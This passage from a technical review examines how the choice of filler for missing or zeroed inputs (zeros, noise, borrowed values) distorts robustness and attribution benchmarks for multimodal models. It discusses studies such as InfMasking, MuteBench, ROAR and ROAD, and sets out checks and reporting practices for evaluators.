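In the last column, zeroing a quarter of the depth values reduces every model's performance more than losing the whole camera image. For MAGIC, the drop is 95 per cent as large as when the entire depth map is zeroed. The filler probably caused most of this damage, rather than the lost information, as in the fusion tests with scattered zeros. If the zeros fall on individual pixels, the chance that all eight neighbours of a missing pixel are also missing is 0.25⁸, or about one in 65,000, so a simple average of neighbouring values could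 restore most of the map.

If a depth map stores distances, a zero represents a surface directly at the sensor, so scattered zeros are false readings. In that case, the condition labelled "missing" partly tests corruption, and the entirely missing condition may too. MAGIC's design could add to the effect because it compares each modality with the combined features to decide which should contribute most, and may give the whole depth map little weight once part of it looks wrong. Filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels and rerunning the test would show how much of the drop came from the zeros.

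### Better with noise, worse without text

The strongest evidence that the two abilities can part comes from a training method published in November 2026. Wen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *InfMasking*, train a network that combines encoded features from several modalities. For each training example, they make several copies with randomly chosen tokens set to zero, and train the network to give the right label for all of them. Using every possible mask would be impractical. The team instead calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the combined vectors over a few masks, and minimises

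−w_c·μ + log ∑ⱼ exp(wⱼ·μ + ½ wⱼᵀΣwⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight vector for class j, and c is the correct class. If the combined vectors are normally distributed, this is an upper limit on the average loss over all masks. The term with Σ grows when masking changes a class's score, so training favours networks whose outputs stay stable under masking.

Wen and colleagues compared InfMasking with the same network trained without the masks. They damaged either the text or the images in four datasets with Gaussian noise or modality dropout, at four levels of severity, giving 32 comparisons for each kind of damage. InfMasking was more accurate in all 32 comparisons with noise and in 27 with dropout. With one modality removed completely, it was more accurate in six of eight comparisons. It was less accurate on two datasets with the text removed, scoring 47.33 per cent against the baseline's 53.21 on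 MOSI, a set of video film reviews, and 61.53 against 64.90 on MAMI, a set of memes.

One possible explanation is that the training zeroes individual tokens, not whole modalities. With 20 tokens and a masking rate of 60 per cent, only about one copy in 27,000 loses all of them, so the training included almost no examples without text.

Another explanation is that InfMasking makes better use of text when it is available. On complete MAMI data, InfMasking scores 69.3 per cent and the baseline 63.4. The baseline scores 64.9 per cent without text, so removing text doesn't lower its score. Like the model in the two-sensor example that always follows B, the baseline looks robust partly because it gets so little from the missing input.

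Neither explanation fits MOSI well. The baseline drops from 72.9 to 53.2 per cent there without text, so it clearly depended on text. Both networks also do worse without text than a model trained on video alone, which scores 57.6 per cent.

The 32 wins under noise are limited evidence of robustness, because InfMasking already leads on complete data. In another test, Wen and colleagues added noise to the text input on MOSI before encoding. At the lowest reported noise level, InfMasking lost 4.2 points and the baseline lost 6.9, so InfMasking tolerated that noise better. At the highest level, InfMasking lost 17.3 points and the baseline lost 17.1, so InfMasking's remaining 2.8-point lead came from its initial advantage.

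The result also complicates the finding that tolerance is specific to the filler. InfMasking trains with zeros, yet its advantage was more consistent under noise than under dropout. Training on scattered zeros may help a network more with partial damage of any kind than with a completely missing input.

### Training with the same gaps

Benchmarks also differ in whether models are trained on the same kind of corruption they are tested on. In *MuteBench*, Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine sets of physiological data, including heart recordings, sleep studies and intensive care records. They removed either whole channels or continuous stretches within channels, at rates of 20 and 50 per cent. Training, validation and test data all had the same kind of gaps at the same rate. The team compares this to data that are already incomplete when they arrive, as hospital records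 often are.

A smaller experiment suggests how much this choice matters. The team trained three models on one heart dataset, PTB-XL, then fitted a new output layer on complete data from another, Chapman-Shaoxing, and introduced gaps only at test time. With half of the channels missing, AUC fell by 0.033 for CLIMB, 0.014 for ShaSpec and 0.070 for Flex-MoE. In the main benchmark, where the models had trained on Chapman-Shaoxing data with the same gaps, the drops were 0.014, 0.006 and 0.046. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, but all three models lost more AUC when the gaps appeared only at test time.

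Zheng and colleagues also conclude that dropout training helps when the share of missing inputs is within the range used in training. Their evidence comes from one model, Maestro, which is trained with up to 40 per cent of the modalities removed. On PPG-DaLiA, a set of recordings from wearable sensors, Maestro's AUC falls from 0.956 on complete data to 0.931 with 20 per cent of channels missing and 0.864 with 50 per cent missing.

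MuteBench has not shown that Maestro's protection ends where its training range ends, though the idea is plausible. At 20 per cent, well within that range, Maestro already lost more performance than four of the other five models did. The 50 per cent test was not clearly outside the range covered in training either, because the training data for that test already lacked half of the channels before Maestro's own dropout removed more. If the two kinds of removal were independent, up to 70 per cent of the channels were missing in training. A fair test would train Maestro with several dropout limits, including none, and check whether performance starts to fall at a different missing rate each time.

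The same paper's comparison of fillers better supports separating missing inputs from corrupted ones. On PTB-XL, Zheng and colleagues replaced the zeros with realistic heart signals from a generative model and retrained three classifiers on the filled data. The generated signals raised AUC by 0.001 to 0.038 when stretches within a lead were missing, but lowered it by 0.006 to 0.028 when whole leads were missing.

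The generator handles each lead separately, so it can use the surviving parts of a lead to fill a gap, but it has no signal to work from when the whole lead is missing. It then produces a plausible heartbeat that may not match the patient's. Zeros mark the lead as missing, while the generated signal hides the failure. The classifiers did worse with generated signals than with zeros in all six comparisons, even though they had trained on such signals. Some of the smaller differences are within the variation between training runs.

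### Training without knowing the test

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MissMAC-Bench*, take the opposite approach for models of sentiment and emotion. Their first rule is that training must not use prior knowledge of what will be missing. They argue that many earlier studies used the same missing rates or masks in training and testing, which gives a model an advantage it would not have in practice. Their second rule is that a single trained model must handle complete inputs and every pattern of missing modalities.

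The first rule allows masks in training, and one group of entrants trains on randomly masked data. Two other entrants, CPM-Net and GCNet, are exempt from the rule because their methods need to know which inputs are missing. On IEMOCAP, a set of acted dialogues, CPM-Net has the highest accuracy at a missing rate of 0.7, with 52.2 per cent against 47.7 for the next model. The exemption may explain part of that lead, although CPM-Net does poorly on the sentiment dataset CMU-MOSEI at the same rate.

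Lin and colleagues say they "masked out" the missing modalities but do not say what they replaced them with, and one of their results shows why this matters. When text is missing on CMU-MOSEI, a model called GMD picks the correct one of seven sentiment levels only 14.8 per cent of the time, while always giving the most common label would be right 41 per cent of the time. Yet the correlation between GMD's predictions and the correct values is 0.427, close to the best result of 0.459, which came from a model with 40.9 per cent accuracy.

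GMD can therefore still distinguish more positive clips from more negative ones using sound and video. Its predictions are probably shifted or stretched, which would sharply lower accuracy without affecting the correlation. The filler could have caused this by pushing every output in the same direction. If so, adding a constant might recover much of the accuracy, and the low score is a poor measure of how well GMD uses the remaining inputs.

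The two benchmarks suit different uses. A hospital with stable recording habits can train a model on the gaps in its own data, so the MuteBench protocol is reasonable there. The developer of a phone app cannot know which microphones and cameras will fail, so the rules of Lin and colleagues suit that case better. Neither benchmark deliberately exposes a model to an unfamiliar filler or includes a noise test.

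### Specialised methods against a simple baseline

A different training problem affects methods designed for missing inputs. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) reimplemented 19 multimodal methods and compared them with a simple baseline under the same conditions. The baseline encodes each modality separately and combines the results in a transformer. When a modality is missing, an attention mask makes the transformer skip it, so the model receives no filler that it could mistake for real input.

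Three of the 19 methods were built for missing modalities. The team tested them at several missing rates on one dataset of hospital patients' laboratory results, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. None reliably outperformed the baseline. At the missing rate used for the paper's main table, the best of the three, IMDer, had an AUC of 0.627, against 0.626 for the baseline. IMDer rebuilds missing modalities with a generative model and took 203 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 14.6 seconds for the baseline.

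Rheude and colleagues suggest that the way such methods are trained may have inflated earlier results. IMDer's public code starts from a network already trained on complete versions of the same data, so the modalities it then "removes" during training are ones the network has already seen. To prevent this, Rheude and colleagues decided before training which modalities each patient would lack and kept those gaps fixed throughout.

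Specialised methods may still help in some settings. On a larger hospital dataset with only laboratory results and X-rays, IMDer scored 0.690 and the baseline 0.660. On a Chinese sentiment dataset, the baseline was ahead by 51.2 to 45.4 per cent. The differences between data splits were often as large as the gaps between methods. The results also do not show whether the baseline would cope if a modality failed undetected and the attention mask let its input through, because there was no noise-fill test.

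### When two tests are enough

The five papers differ in how clearly they identify the filler.

| Paper | What replaces a missing modality | Where the paper says so |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Zeros | In the description of the test |
| Wen and colleagues | Zeros for tokens in training; unnamed for modality dropout in testing | In the description of the method |
| Zheng and colleagues | Zeros, along with a record of what is missing | In the captions of two results tables |
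| Lin and colleagues | Unnamed | Nowhere |
| Rheude and colleagues | Nothing, for the baseline | In the description of the model |

Even where the filler is clear, the argument for separate tests depends on what a dead sensor outputs. Liao and colleagues state that a sensor that fails completely outputs only zeros, but they give no evidence for this. Frozen camera frames and humming cables would be exceptions. Benchmark designers also disagree about whether zeros count as missing data or noise. Lin and colleagues plan to add noise tests, and they list muted audio and black screens as types of noise, which Liao and colleagues would count as missing data.

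A developer can make the assumption true by adding a component that detects failed sensors and writes zeros in their place. The zero-fill score then describes the system only when detection works. If the detector catches a share d of failures, accuracy during failures is

d × (accuracy with zeros) + (1 − d) × (accuracy with what the failed sensor delivers)

In the two-sensor example, the model scores 70 per cent with zeros and 50 per cent with random readings. With a detector that catches 80 per cent of failures, it scores 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 per cent.

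The existing noise tests do not measure the second accuracy in this formula. Liao and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues in their Gaussian tests, add noise to a signal that is still present, whereas an undetected dead sensor delivers no signal. Noise-fill is one way to simulate that failure, which a benchmark can miss even if it tests both absent and corrupted inputs.

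## How evaluators check whether a score depends on the filler

A test with a single filler cannot show how much its score depends on that filler, so evaluators can use seven checks to find out. Four need only the trained model and some test data, and the other three require training at least one more model.

### Swapping the filler

The evaluator saves the masks from the original test, then repeats the test with other fillers in the same positions. Every run removes the same information, so any difference in the score must come from the filler.

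Scale-matched noise and values borrowed from another test example both make good comparisons with zeros. Scale-matched noise draws each missing value from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and variance in the training data. This avoids the main uncertainty in the emotion tests, where nobody outside the team knows how large the noise was. For borrowed values, the other example is picked without regard to its label. Copying the whole missing stretch from one example is best, because the values then at least fit each other.

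Noise can match the mean and variance of real readings and still be unrealistic. In the two-sensor example, the log-odds model scores 56 per cent when the filler is matched normal noise and 50 per cent when it is borrowed readings, which are always +1 or −1.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) follows this procedure closely, but it replaces internal parts of the language model GPT-2 small instead of its inputs. It uses zeros, averages, borrowed values and matched Gaussian noise as fillers to test a method for finding parts that take over when others fail. It draws each random replacement once and uses it in both conditions being compared, so a difference between the conditions cannot come from different draws. Across the four fillers, the method's AUC ranged from 0.941 to 0.974, and a simpler method's ranged from 0.603 to 0.753. The simpler method's score depended noticeably on the filler,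 but the first method scored higher with all four.

An evaluator should report how much scores differ between fillers, which matters for deciding whether a model is good enough, and any change in the ranking of models, which matters for choosing between them. With random fillers, the evaluator needs several draws to tell a real difference from chance.

Different fillers can produce similar scores and still all be harmful. Black, grey and random colours all did similar damage to ResNet-50, and only methods that avoided such patches showed how much of the damage came from the filler. Swapping fillers also cannot reveal information that leaks through encoded features, because the remaining values carry that information.

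### Crossing training and test fillers

To find out whether a model has learned to tolerate only one filler, the evaluator trains several copies of the same architecture, each with a different filler for the gaps in its training data, and one copy on complete data. The evaluator then tests every copy with every filler. If a copy does well only with the filler it was trained on, its tolerance is specific to that filler. If a copy trained with zeros also does well with noise and borrowed values, it has probably learned something more general. The copy trained on complete data shows how each filler affects a model trained without gaps.

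Published experiments usually cover only part of this grid. For example, one of the two PANNs audio networks was trained with masking and the other without, but nobody trained a third with noise in the gaps.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) made an influential early comparison in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on complete pictures fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. New copies trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels was enough for most of the original accuracy, so lost information cannot explain the first network's collapse.

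Hooker's team wanted to test attribution methods, which rank inputs by how much they matter to a prediction. Their procedure, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test picture with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top-ranked share with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.

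The further accuracy falls, the better the method is supposed to be at finding important pixels. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting and included a random ranking as a control.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, extended the comparison to three fillers. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, on which their network was 84.5 per cent accurate. The table shows accuracy after they removed the half of the pixels that one attribution method ranked highest.

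| Filler | Original network | Retrained with the same filler |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 14.7% | 75.0% |
| Estimates from neighbouring pixels, plus a little noise | 45.6% | 67.5% |
| Pixels from a generative network | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Retraining adds 60 points with the average colour but only 4 with generated pixels, which suggests that the generated pixels were much less unfamiliar to the original network. The grid is still incomplete because only the original network was tested with fillers it had not been trained on. As with the ResNet-50 retrained on black squares, the scores after retraining describe new networks, not the original one.

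In the right-hand column, the average colour gives the highest accuracy after retraining, even though it is the crudest of the three fillers and all three hide the same pixels. The shape of the mask explains this result.

### Training a model on the mask alone

A mask, which records which inputs are missing, can carry information about the answer. To measure this, the evaluator trains a classifier on the mask alone, as a list of ones and zeros, and tests it on new examples. The evaluator should compare the result with always choosing the most common class. If the classifier does better, the mask is informative.

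In the two-sensor example, A is missing from 40 per cent of positive cases and 10 per cent of negative ones. A classifier given only the mask would predict +1 when A is missing and −1 otherwise. It would be right on 40 per cent of the positive cases and 90 per cent of the negative ones, or 65 per cent overall if the classes are the same size. When the masks come from a random number generator, the classifier should do no better than chance, and a higher score points to a bug.

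Rong and colleagues found that ROAR's masks reveal a surprising amount about the class. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object's pixels, and the evaluator paints them grey. A retrained network can still answer correctly every time from the position of the grey patch, so ROAR would give the good method a bad score.

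The general argument uses mutual information, written I(X; C), which is the number of bits that X provides about the class C. Let x′ be the filled picture and M the mask. The information in both together can be added up in two orders, starting with either one:

I(x′; C) + I(M; C | x′) = I(M; C) + I(x′; C | M)

The vertical bar means "given", so I(M; C | x′) is what the mask adds for someone who has already seen the picture. Rearranging gives

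I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, I(x′; C | M) is the evidence in the picture beyond what the mask reveals, which the evaluator wants to measure. I(M; C) is the information in the mask's shape, and the last term partly offsets it. With a constant filler, a network can recover the mask from the picture, so the mask adds no new information. The last term is then zero, and all the information in the mask's shape counts towards the score. If the filler hides the mask well, the last two terms nearly cancel.

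In the left-or-right task, the mask provides one bit and the remaining pixels provide none. Grey filler gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy. An undetectable filler would give 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, so the network would have to guess.

The effect was large on real pictures. On CIFAR-10, a network that received only the masks reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 85 per cent for one that received complete pictures. When the filler was the average colour, a small detector network could also distinguish filled pixels from original ones almost without error.

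The team's remedy, noisy linear imputation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network cannot learn to spot exact averages. The detector made many more mistakes with this filler.

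It also made evaluations agree more closely. The table gives the rank correlation between orderings of eight attribution methods, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Orderings compared | Average colour | Noisy linear filler |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the most or the least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, most important pixels first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
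| With or without retraining, least important pixels first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now made little difference to the order, Rong's team dropped it and named the result ROAD, for remove and debias. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour. But on a larger set of food photographs, the agreement between the two removal orders improved with retraining but got slightly worse without it.

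The lesson applies to missing-input tests wherever the gaps depend on the content. For example, a mask may follow the outline of a pair of sunglasses, or a face tracker may lose people when they turn away in anger. The mask-only classifier shows that a cue exists, but not that the model under test uses it. The cue may also duplicate information in the remaining inputs.

### What later work changed

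ROAD left open how to evaluate attribution methods. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the importance maps before running ROAR and ROAD. Blurring a map without consulting the network cannot add information about how the network works, so it should not improve an attribution method's score. Yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD.

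This is probably because blurring turns scattered masks into compact ones. On photographs of 200 bird species, retrained networks were 71.0 per cent accurate when a random half of the pixels was missing, but 28.2 per cent accurate when the missing half was a single rectangle. Neighbouring pixels can replace scattered missing ones, but not a bird's whole head. A method can therefore get a better score just by choosing pixels that lie close together.

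The 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* found that evaluation scores, including ROAD's, vary widely with the network, the dataset and the stage of training. To account for such variation, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) ranks methods across many settings instead of one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still calls ROAR one of the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD alongside tests that don't hide any of the input, such as checking whether the highlighted area matches the object.

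### Feeding an input made only of filler

One check is to replace every input with the filler and see what the model predicts. One run is enough for a constant filler, but a random filler needs many draws. The prediction shows which output the filler biases the model toward when there is no other evidence.

The audio classifiers that labelled zeros "Silence" and noise "White noise" are the clearest case. The check would also be useful for the fusion models. If the LSTM predicts a current near zero from an input of zeros, that would support the suspicion that it treats a gap in the data as the end of the plasma.

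The evaluator should compare the prediction with the share of each class in the training data, not with equal confidence in every class. Accuracy is a poor guide here, because a constant answer can be right by luck. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions about videos, replacing frames with black and words with spaces. On 60 questions about very long videos, the InternVideo model scored 25 per cent with complete input and 33 per cent with everything hidden. Three of the other models also scored about 33 per cent that way. Probably all four chose the same letter every time, and that letter was correct for 20 of the 60 questions.

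A model that responds neutrally to an input made entirely of filler may not respond neutrally to one that is only partly filled. For example, black patches create sharp edges only when some of the picture remains.

### Hiding content that does not matter

As a control, an evaluator can hide input that is irrelevant to the task. If performance still drops, the filler must have caused the drop. The control should hide as much input as the main test does, in the same arrangement.

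*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies which parts of a document, recording or video a language model relies on for its answers. In the document test, the model answered a question using 15 extracts, a mix of text passages and images. The researchers then hid some extracts and measured how much less probable the model's original answer became.

The drop was measured in nats per token. A token is a word or part of a word, and a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, just as a bit is based on base-2 logarithms. A drop of d nats per token multiplies the probability of a typical token by e⁻ᵈ.

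Replacing one random passage with blank tokens lowered the log-probability by 0.03 nats per token, leaving 97 per cent of the original probability. Replacing every token of the passage with the same average vector lowered it by 1.70 nats, leaving 18 per cent. This drop was the same whichever passage the vector replaced, so nearly all of it came from the filler. Replacing the passage ranked as most important with a neutral placeholder lowered the log-probability by only 0.31 nats. A test with the average vector would therefore have made a useless passage look more than five times as important as the best one.

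Yan and colleagues dropped the average vector as a filler for documents because, although it may be harmless in one position, no real passage consists of the same vector repeated dozens of times. For sound and video, the average vector gave much the same results as silence and black frames.

Hiding random parts of the input as a control can also correct the main result. Yan's team measured the drop from hiding the selected parts and subtracted the drop from hiding random parts. With a fifth of the audio hidden, the difference for one model was 0.069 nats with silence and 0.078 with the average vector. This correction assumes that the filler does equal damage wherever it is placed, and that assumption fails if the model's output has already collapsed.

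The arrangement of hidden pixels matters because of the effect Song's team found with rectangles and scattered pixels. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) offers a way to separate the effect of arrangement from that of location. It uses an attribution method to select a region, then hides random pixels within it. Comparing this with hiding the top-ranked pixels in order varies how scattered the gaps are while keeping their location similar.

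Truly irrelevant content is hard to find. About 19 per cent of the extracts in the document test contained evidence for the answer, so even the 0.03 nats may include some real loss. An input can also matter to the model without being related to the label. Hooker's team built an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features were related to the label, but all 16 shared a source of noise. Hiding the other 12 quickly lowered the accuracy of the original model, which had probably used them to cancel that noise. A retrained model lost no accuracy until some of the 4 informative features were hidden too.

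### Comparing with a model that never had the input

The evaluator trains a separate model on only the remaining inputs and compares its score with the original model's score when a filler replaces the missing inputs. If the original does worse, either it is not making full use of the remaining inputs or the filler is causing errors. This happened with the speech recogniser that made more errors without video than an audio-only system did.

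If the original model scores about the same as the comparison model, it handles the missing input well. It may even score higher if it learned something useful from training on several modalities, or if encoded features leak information about the missing input.

The comparison also shows whether the missing input helped the model much. In the sentiment study by Kong and colleagues, the average error of a text-only model across a range of gaps was only 0.0044 higher than the full model's. Training without gaps raised the error by 0.0095. Both differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. A high robustness score when sound or video is missing would be weak evidence of robustness, since the model gains so little from them.

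Blanking an input in the original model cannot replace this check. On one of Pollard and Wray's datasets, VideoLLaMA3 answered 70 per cent of 50 questions correctly with video and 44 per cent with black frames, where guessing would give 20 per cent. The text alone is therefore enough to answer at least about 44 per cent of the questions. A model trained only on text might do much better, in which case the black frames caused part of the drop.

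Each combination of missing modalities needs its own comparison model. A system with three modalities needs six, excluding the case where all three are missing. The comparison models also need as much tuning as the original, or the original will look better than it is.

### Testing on recorded failures

To find out which filler comes closest to reality, the evaluator needs recordings of real failures, including whatever the broken sensor delivered. None of the other checks can show this. The recordings must contain raw data, because logging software may have replaced a faulty reading with a zero.

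The evaluator can run the model on these recordings directly. This keeps the circumstances of the failure, but there is no complete version of the same example to compare with. Failures may also be more common in difficult conditions, such as heavy rain, in which case a low score is partly due to the rain.

Alternatively, the evaluator can copy the broken sensor's output into complete test examples. Each example then has a clean version, and the evaluator can compare the score with those for zeros and noise in the same positions. If zeros give nearly the same score as the copied failures, the zero-fill test is a good stand-in for that fault. This approach loses any link between the failure and the conditions in which it occurred.

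Real failures are often too few for precise results. With 50 failures and an accuracy of 70 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 13 points either way. But even a small collection can expose a badly designed test. In the MAST records, gaps mostly came at the start of a shot, while the most damaging zero-fill tests put them at the end of the window.

### When a gap between fillers points to a shortcut

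A model can score well with zeros and badly with noise without having learned a shortcut, because the noise may be too large or the zeros may add nothing to the model's sums. If the filler is values borrowed from another example, any model that uses the input properly will sometimes give the answer that fits that other example, because the values are real evidence for it.

Three versions of the two-sensor model show the problem. The first was trained on complete data. The second was trained with modality dropout, with gaps unrelated to the label. The third was trained on data in which A was missing from 40 per cent of positive cases and 10 per cent of negative ones, with zeros in the gaps. The accuracies below are for cases without A.

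| Training | Zeros, natural gaps | Random readings, natural gaps | Zeros, gaps unrelated to the label | Probability of +1 when both sensors are zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 70% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Modality dropout | 70% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Gaps that predict the label | 80% | 50% | 50% | 80% |

The last column assumes that a zero from B adds nothing. All three models lose at least 20 points when random readings replace the zeros, but only the last model uses the fact that an input is missing to predict the label.

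Three results together would establish this for a real model:

- A classifier trained on the mask alone beats chance, so the gaps contain a cue.
- The model's answer to pure filler leans towards the class that the gaps predict, so the model has probably learned the cue.
- Accuracy falls when the evaluator assigns the same number of gaps without regard to the label and keeps the filler unchanged, so the score depends on the cue.

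The last result is the most direct. To get it, the evaluator should start from complete examples and weight each class equally, because most complete examples may belong to one class. The evaluator can then confirm the cause by training a copy of the model on data whose gaps are unrelated to the label. If the copy does not lean towards one class, the original learned the shortcut from the gaps in its training data.

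These tests cannot tell the first two models apart, because both behave identically in every column. To distinguish them, evaluators must know how the models were trained or fill the missing inputs with an unfamiliar constant, such as 0.1.

### What to report

Few papers give enough detail for another team to repeat the test. *Sparse-by-Design Cross-Modality Prediction* (2026) comes close. It replaces a modality with a zero vector in 10, 30 or 50 per cent of cases, and in a separate test adds noise whose standard deviation is 5, 10 or 20 per cent of each feature's. But it treats changing the raw inputs and changing their encoded versions as equivalent, although the two can give very different scores.

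To make a score reproducible, a report should state:

- the exact filler, and whether it goes in before or after scaling and encoding;
- for random fillers, the distribution, its size relative to each feature, and the number of draws;
- how the masks were made, including the missing rate and whether gaps are scattered or continuous, preferably with the masks themselves;
- whether the model receives the mask, and which gaps and fillers it met in training;
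- the scores on complete input and under each filler, the score for always giving the most common answer, and the variation between training runs;
- the real failure that the test is meant to represent.
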